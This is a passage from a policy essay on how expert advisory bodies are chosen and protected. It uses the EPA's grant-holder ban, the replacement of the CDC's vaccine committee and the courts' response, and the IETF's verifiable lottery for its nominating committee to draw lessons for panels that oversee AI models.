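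Pruitt argued that EPA grants could create the "appearance or reality" of interference with members' independence, according to EHS Daily Advisor (2019). The EPA also wanted members from more states, and regular rotation to bring in fresh perspectives. The EPA calculated that members of its three main panels had received about $77 million in grants over three years while serving, according to The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels*.

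This was a reasonable worry, since a scientist whose laboratory depends on EPA money may hesitate to tell the agency that its science is weak. Critics replied that the EPA awards grants through competitive peer review and cannot dictate the research's conclusions. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief, Injunctive Relief, and Vacatur* (2018) argued that the directive made it harder for the committees to give expert and balanced advice.

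The exemption is hard to defend by Pruitt's own reasoning, because a state environment department with an EPA grant also depends on the agency. The directive did not similarly bar people who worked for companies the EPA regulates. Membership shifted from university researchers toward industry and state governments, according to *EPA*, a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The EPA also stopped its usual practice of appointing members to two consecutive three-year terms, so it lost people just as they had learned the work.

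A ban on one kind of tie can have this effect even if nobody looks at the candidates' opinions. Suppose 40 qualified people are available: 20 academics, 12 company employees and eight state officials. If 12 of the academics hold grants from the agency, a ban on grant holders leaves 28 candidates. The academics' share falls from 50% to 29%, and the companies' share rises from 30% to 43%. If academics and company scientists tend to judge pollution risks differently, the committee's average view shifts too.

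AI bodies could do the same by accident. A ban on anyone who has worked under contract to a developer would remove many of the people who have tested frontier models. A ban on anyone funded by charities concerned about AI risk would remove a different group, who are probably more worried about that risk. Before adopting either rule, a body should work out who would still be eligible.

There are signs that the EPA intended this effect. More than 700 pages of internal records show that the agency relied heavily on Republican politicians and advocacy groups when it drew up the policy. E&E News' *GOP lawmakers, industry had EPA's ear on advisory panels* found little evidence in the records that officials had weighed the concerns of mainstream scientific organisations.

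The ban lasted less than three years. In 2020 a federal court in New York and an appeals court in Washington ruled that the EPA had not properly explained why it was abandoning its earlier practice. The federal appeals court in Boston held that judges could review whether the directive left the committees fairly balanced. The EPA dropped the ban that year.

A government that dismisses a whole committee to correct its balance gives the next government a precedent for doing the same. In March 2021 the Biden administration's EPA head, Michael Regan, dismissed everyone on the agency's two most prominent science boards and invited new applications. He wanted to undo the effects of Pruitt's policy, but his method was more drastic. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the members of the same two boards.

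### The case for removing the vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who should receive which vaccines. If the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts its recommendations, they help determine what insurers must cover and which vaccines children can get free. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, dismissed every member. The health department presented this as a way to restore public trust (HHS, 2025).

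Kennedy said the committee was "plagued with persistent conflicts of interest" and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, according to The Nightly's *RFK Jr. removes all members of CDC panel advising US on vaccines*. AP (2025) noted that members routinely disclosed possible conflicts at the start of public meetings. Two months later, Genevieve Kanter, who had studied votes on drug committees, and her colleagues published a count of these disclosures in the medical journal JAMA. They found that the share of members declaring a conflict at a meeting had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

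Kennedy's complaint therefore had some basis in the committee's history but little in its recent record, since five per cent of 17 members is less than one person. That figure relies on what members chose to declare, so it may be too low, but the department could have investigated individual members or asked them to recuse themselves instead of replacing the whole committee.

His second argument was about timing. BioWorld reported that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that the department said this would have prevented the next administration from choosing a majority until 2028. The outgoing health secretary also approved eight appointments shortly before leaving office in January 2025. The encyclopedia article *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* quotes a description of these approvals as an attempt to protect the panel's scientific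 integrity from the incoming administration.

The complaint about block appointments is fair. Members serve overlapping terms of up to four years, so about four seats on a committee of 17 should fall vacant each year, and making 13 appointments in one year defeats much of the purpose of overlapping terms. But the block appointments probably delayed the Trump administration in appointing a majority by only about a year. Even with 16 seats and four vacancies a year, a new president would fill eight seats in two years and gain a majority only in the third.

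The fact that all the members were Biden appointees is weaker evidence of packing, because with four-year terms, any president who serves four years and fills every vacancy will have appointed the whole committee by the end. Preventing this would require terms that outlast a presidency, or having someone other than the government choose some members.

Critics also saw the old committee as closed and self-renewing. Recruiters emailed current and former members, medical organisations and academic centres, and a steering committee reviewed the applicants. Murphy says the process usually took about two years. Insiders clearly played a large part, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* explains that anyone could apply.

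Kennedy's replacement process was less open. He named the first new members two days after the dismissals. The department published no call for candidates and ignored the year-round online applications. Even if the search began when Kennedy took office in February, it lasted less than four months.

### The new members and their votes

By March 2026 the committee had 15 members. Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, compared their published biographies with the committee's charter, which required knowledge of immunisation or expertise in vaccines.

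| Judge's assessment | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful experience with vaccines, on the most generous reading | 6 | Includes two recent appointees whose qualifications he assumed |
| Some arguably relevant experience, but not enough | 3 | A professor of operations management; a scientist who worked on mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s |
| No apparent expertise in vaccines | 6 | A psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon, an emergency doctor |

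Murphy accepted that many of the members were experts in their own fields, and that fuller evidence might show more relevant experience. The government had offered only the summaries on the committee's website. Several members would still have been useful on a broader health panel. The operations researcher, for example, could probably examine a safety analysis well, but he could not replace someone who had spent years running vaccine trials.

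The new committee began voting on 26 June 2025, 15 days after the first appointments. None of its voting members had served on the previous committee. Kennedy also removed medical organisations, which he called special interest groups, from the working groups that review evidence before each vote. These organisations could have passed on some of the previous committee's experience to the new members.

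The recommendations changed quickly:

- In June 2025 the committee called for an end to thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, in flu vaccines.
- In September it voted to replace routine COVID vaccination with individual decisions. It also recommended against the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four, according to Lee (2025), in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*.
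- In December it voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide individually on hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, if the mother tests negative.

Kevin Ault, a former member, said that the committee considered only one of the dozens of studies on the hepatitis B birth dose, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. The new members might have reached the same conclusions with more preparation, because many of them already doubted vaccine safety. We therefore can't tell from their votes how much of the change came from lost experience and how much from different views. An experienced minority would at least have known which studies were missing.

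### What the courts could repair

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that they were likely to prove that the new committee was unlawfully unbalanced. He suspended 13 appointments and all the new committee's votes. In January the CDC had decided, without consulting the committee, to cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, and he suspended that decision too.

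The government had asked Murphy to suspend only as many members as necessary to restore the balance. He refused because the whole selection process looked flawed to him, and because picking individuals would have meant choosing the committee himself. He did not reinstate the 17 former members. Michigan Public's *RFK Jr. boots all members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee* (2025) had reported that Kennedy had the legal authority to replace them, although dismissing everyone broke with precedent.

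The ruling left two members, too few to hold a vote. The government appealed only the part of the order that suspended the appointments, and in June it asked the appeals court to speed up the case. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, argued for the government that an appointment harms nobody until the CDC acts on the committee's advice. They said the EPA case was different because Pruitt had issued a written rule excluding a whole class of scientists, whereas Kennedy had made separate personnel choices. They also warned that judges would end up checking the credentials of advisers across the government.

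If the appeals court accepts this difference, governments will have an unfortunate incentive to replace everyone without explanation, because that will be harder to challenge than a written policy that excludes some scientists. But the warning about judges is reasonable, since courts are poorly placed to decide whether a particular epidemiologist knows enough about vaccines.

At a hearing on 6 October, some of the appeals judges seemed doubtful about Murphy's order. The chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. In November, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) noted that the department was taking nominations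 for new members until 31 December.

Meanwhile, questions such as whether to offer an extra early measles dose during an outbreak went unanswered. Medical societies published their own recommendations. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this a "Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace a working committee.

The government has also changed the standard a court would use to judge the next committee. Since December 2025, federal regulations have no longer required agencies to write a plan for balancing each committee's membership. In June 2026 the vaccine committee received a new charter that also directs it to consider ways of preventing disease other than vaccination. AONL's *HHS releases new charter for vaccine committee* reported that the charter asks members collectively to have "a balanced range of scientific, clinical and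 public health expertise" instead of requiring them to be vaccine experts. The department says the charter preserves the committee's mission. But Murphy judged the members against the old charter, and a government can make almost any membership look balanced by rewriting the committee's functions.

### Which safeguards worked

| Safeguard | EPA boards | Vaccine committee |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Failed: whole boards lost their seats in 2021 and 2025 | Failed: Kennedy dismissed members before their terms ended |
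| Removal only for cause | None | None |
| Outside nomination | Did not limit the administrator's choice | Kennedy bypassed the usual process |
| Legal duty of balance | Allowed a court challenge | Stopped the new committee after nine months, but left none able to meet |
| Duty to explain a change | Ended the ban on grant holders | Helped to block the appointments and the shorter vaccine schedule |

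Staggered terms preserve experience only if members can finish them. An AI panel should therefore combine staggered terms with a rule against removing members without a stated cause, such as misconduct, an undeclared conflict or repeated absence. Otherwise its members are hardly more secure than the heads of the US testing centre, who took office and left within months.

In a fast-moving field, protecting members from removal also protects those whose knowledge is out of date. Short terms reduce the problem. If members of an AI panel served three years and a third of the seats changed each year, a new government could appoint two-thirds of the panel within two years, but it could not replace everyone at once. The rules should also stop an outgoing government from filling seats before they fall vacant, which would address Kennedy's fairest complaint.

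Letting outside groups nominate members would help if the nominations were binding. Scientific academies and consumer groups could each propose several names for a seat, and the minister would have to choose from the list or publish reasons for rejecting it. But if the same few academies nominated everyone, the panel could become as self-renewing as critics believed the old vaccine committee was.

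A panel with secure seats can still be ignored. Kennedy changed COVID recommendations before he dismissed the old committee, and the CDC bypassed his own appointees when it cut the childhood schedule. Murphy held that the CDC had to obtain the committee's recommendation first, and the government did not appeal that part of his order. An equivalent law for AI would require the regulator to obtain the panel's advice before changing a testing requirement. The EU already has a narrow version of this rule, which requires the Commission to consult its advisory forum when it requests new standards.

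## The Internet Engineering Task Force: leaders chosen by a random panel of participants

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the technical standards behind the internet. Each year a lottery picks ten volunteers from recent participants, and those ten select people for the leadership posts that are due for review. Nobody has as much control over the IETF's leadership as US officials had over advisory committees, which they could replace entirely because they chose the members.

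The IETF has no members, and anyone can join a working group as an individual. Governments have no formal role. There are also no national delegations, which on the European standards committee for AI can let one company's staff speak several times. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how working groups decide by "rough consensus". Participants often hum for or against a proposal instead of voting, and the group's chair judges whether they agree. Above the working groups, a steering group gives final approval to standards, and an architecture board sets the long-term technical direction. Most of the leaders the ten volunteers choose sit on these two bodies.

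### From volunteering to a new leader

The IETF publishes its standards and its own rules as numbered documents called RFCs. The main rules on choosing leaders are in RFC 8713, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*. The yearly procedure has six steps:

1. The president of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, appoints a chair for the nominating committee. The chair has no vote on candidates.
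2. The chair lists the posts due for review and gives people at least 30 days to volunteer for the committee. Current leaders may not volunteer.
3. The chair publishes the names of all eligible volunteers and explains how the draw will work.
4. The draw fills the ten voting seats, with no more than two for any one employer. Anyone in the IETF then has at least a week to challenge the result.
5. The committee collects nominations and confidential comments, and picks one candidate for each post. Its own members cannot be candidates.
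6. Another body confirms or rejects each candidate. The architecture board does this for the steering group, and the Internet Society's trustees do it for the architecture board. After a rejection, the committee has to propose someone else.

Volunteers must have taken part in the IETF recently. *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) sets out the current test, which people can pass in any of three ways: by attending three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online; by serving as chair or secretary of a working group in the past three years; or by writing or editing at least two of the IETF's RFCs in the past five years.

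The committee gets ten new voters every year, but some experience carries over because the previous chair stays on as an adviser and each committee's 15-month term overlaps with the next by about three months.

Participants can also remove a leader between reviews. If 20 people who meet the attendance test sign a petition, the IETF sets up a recall committee in the same way. Removal requires the votes of three-quarters of the committee's members.

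### A lottery that anyone can check

In the mid-1990s a member of the clergy drew the names for the nominating committee (NomCom) from slips of paper, according to BTW Media's *The NomCom lottery and the insider pool*. Today the committee's chair normally uses a method from Eastlake (2004), *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, which lets outsiders repeat the draw.

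The chair numbers the volunteers and names public lotteries that have not yet taken place. After the draws, the chair joins the winning numbers into a line of text and applies a hash function, which turns any text into a large number that looks random. The chair divides this number by the number of volunteers, and the remainder plus one is the list position of the first person selected. To pick the next person, the chair adds a different counter to the text, calculates a new hash and divides it by the number of volunteers remaining.

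In July 2026 there were 168 volunteers for the IETF's nominating committee (NomCom). The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named four lotteries, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, as the source of random numbers for the draw. The first hash of these numbers gave volunteer number 21, an employee of the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. Nobody challenged the result.

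The list of volunteers must not change once it is public, because adding or removing a name could change who else is selected. If a volunteer turns out to be ineligible, the chair leaves the name on the list and skips it if it is drawn. The chair also skips anyone whose selection would exceed the employer limit.

### One company with 30 of 100 volunteers

Suppose one company employs 30 of 100 eligible volunteers. Without a limit on seats, its chance of winning exactly k of the ten is

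C(30, k) × C(70, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The chances of no seats, one seat and two seats add up to 37.3%, so the company would win more than two seats 62.7% of the time.

With the cap, the chair skips the company's third and later names and continues down the list. The cap doesn't change draws that give the company one seat or none, and in all other draws the company gets exactly two.

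| Seats won by the company | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 20.8% | 0 |
| 5 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 6 or more | 3.9% | 0 |

The company's average falls from 3 seats to 1.84. Each of its volunteers has a 6.1% chance of a seat instead of 10%, and each other volunteer's chance rises to 11.7%, assuming no other employer reaches the cap.

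The cap limited Huawei to two of the ten seats in 2026. According to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026), people from companies in the Huawei group were drawn third, fifth, seventh, ninth and eleventh. Without the cap, Huawei would have had four seats. The other two went to employees of Nokia and Zscaler instead.

The cap also makes it much harder to take over the committee. Duke calculates that without the cap, an organisation facing 300 ordinary volunteers would need 365 of its own for an even chance of winning at least six seats. With it, the organisation would need at least two allied organisations, or volunteers who hid their connection to it.

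Employers still have some reason to encourage staff to volunteer. If the company in the example had supplied only ten of the 100 volunteers, it would have won 0.93 seats on average, about half as many as with 30.

### Who is in the pool

The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 people with their affiliations. Huawei had 30 of them, Cisco 20, Nokia 15 and Juniper 12, so these four companies supplied 40% of the pool. Without the two-seat cap, Huawei would have won more than two seats in about 19% of random draws.

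The cap applies to each employer separately and does not limit how many seats an industry holds. On the 2026 committee, employees of five makers of network equipment (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE) have six of the ten seats. The cap would not stop these six from forming a majority if they all wanted the same kind of leader, although their companies compete and there is no sign that they act together.

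It also relies on people to state their affiliation honestly. The IETF does not routinely check, and someone who writes "self" or "independent" does not have to name their clients. But the list is public, unlike that of the European standards committee for AI, so other participants can spot a false entry.

Authorship is concentrated too. Bucknall and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the most influential 10% of individual contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft RFCs from 2010 to 2019. They add that many key protocols came from contributors at a handful of companies. People in leadership roles also account for a disproportionate and growing share of email discussion, according to *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023). The directors at the top of the hierarchy made up less than 1% of active participants.

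### Who has the time

In a survey the IETF (2026) published in July, regular participants reported spending a median of six hours a week on its work, which adds up to nearly eight full working weeks a year. An engineer whose employer counts this as part of the job can manage it far more easily than a volunteer at a small charity. APNIC's *The results of the first IETF Community Survey* (2021) reported that only a third of the time people gave to the IETF was their own.

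About 64% of respondents to the recent survey were corporate employees. Of the statements about working groups, respondents agreed least with the one that people contribute as individuals and not for their employers. They agreed much more that working groups reach decisions by rough consensus. They seem to see company influence as a normal part of the work, and most do not think it has broken the process.

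The strongest complaint about eligibility used to be the cost of travel. Until the pandemic, volunteers in practice had to attend three of the last five meetings in person, which Duke acknowledges had always excluded some people. But a week of travel showed commitment, and volunteers who had met the candidates could perhaps judge them better. In 2020 and 2021 the IETF held six meetings in a row online, so nobody would have qualified under the old rule. It began counting online attendance as an experiment and made the change permanent in 2023.

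A volunteer can now qualify by logging in to one session at each of three meetings, and the IETF has generally offered a way to attend online without a fee. This also makes it cheaper for a company to fill the pool with volunteers, or for one person to register under several names. Duke responds that qualifying by attendance still takes at least eight months, which gives others time to notice a sudden rise in unfamiliar names.

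Attending online saves participants money but not much time. BTW Media argues that the IETF should pay for people's time as well as their travel, and publish figures on who volunteers. Such payments would probably help independent participants more than any further change to the attendance rule, but they would be expensive for an organisation that depends on unpaid work.

### How long leaders serve

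Members of the steering group and the architecture board normally serve two-year terms, and about half the seats come up for review each year, so a single committee cannot replace all the leaders at once. The current committee is filling seven steering group seats and six board seats, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027* (2026).

Neither body has a term limit. The committee chooses between the incumbent and someone it thinks would do the job better, and it may consider length of service. In January 2026 it chose the sitting IETF chair, Roman Danyliw, for another term.

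There is little evidence on how long leaders usually stay. The IETF's page on the 2025–26 round shows that five of the seven steering group members under review were willing to continue. If five-sevenths of leaders stayed on at each review, they would serve seven years on average. The true figure is probably lower, because the committee can turn incumbents down. But some regular participants used an open question in the IETF's survey to ask for term limits, so they think leaders stay too long or at least want a guarantee that they won't.

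### A draw for confidential work

The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry's own body for AI agent standards, works very differently from the IETF. It oversees the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each appoint a member of its governing board, while the next tier of members shares one seat. The protocol's two lead maintainers hold their posts for life, and ordinary contributors cannot remove them. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused this power, but they point out that outsiders could do little if someone did. They do not want the foundation to copy the IETF exactly.

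A body that reads confidential model evaluations cannot admit everyone who is interested. It could still use a lottery like the IETF's, which picks the people who choose the leaders, and those people can look for expertise. A government could draw ten qualified people by lot each year to nominate members of its scientific panel. A minister could reject a nominee but would have to ask the ten for another name. The ten would not need clearance to read developers' secrets, because they would not see any model evaluations.

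The body could also choose each model's reviewers by lot from a pool of specialists it had already vetted, so that neither the developer nor an official could pick a sympathetic reviewer. In the EU, the pool could include qualified people on the scientific panel's reserve list. The IETF's committee receives private comments about named candidates, which is some evidence that people chosen by lot can handle confidential material. But a leaked account of how to get a model to help with a biological weapon would do far more harm than a leaked comment about a candidate, so security checks would have to come before the draw.

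The IETF's rules would need several changes for this purpose:

- **More recent experience.** Someone who last wrote an IETF standard five years ago may still understand the organisation well. Five-year-old experience of testing AI models would be of little use, so the limit should be a year or two.
- **A joint cap on developers.** With two seats for each employer, staff from five developers could fill all ten. Excluding current employees would leave former employees and contractors. If half of a pool of 40 had such ties, a simple draw of ten would give them six or more seats about 36% of the time. A cap on the whole group would prevent this.
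- **A way to protect names.** Where specialists' identities are sensitive, the body could publish only the numbers on its list. An outside auditor could hold the matching names and confirm that nobody had changed them after the lottery.
- **Payment.** A random draw gives people an equal chance to serve only if they can afford to accept. Paying ten people for a few weeks' work would cost little compared with running a testing institute.

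The body would also have to hold a separate lottery for each speciality, because a cybersecurity expert cannot replace a biologist. In some subjects, very few candidates may remain after conflict-of-interest and security checks. If only three people can judge a test of biological risk and the review needs all three, a lottery would serve no purpose until the body has trained or recruited more.
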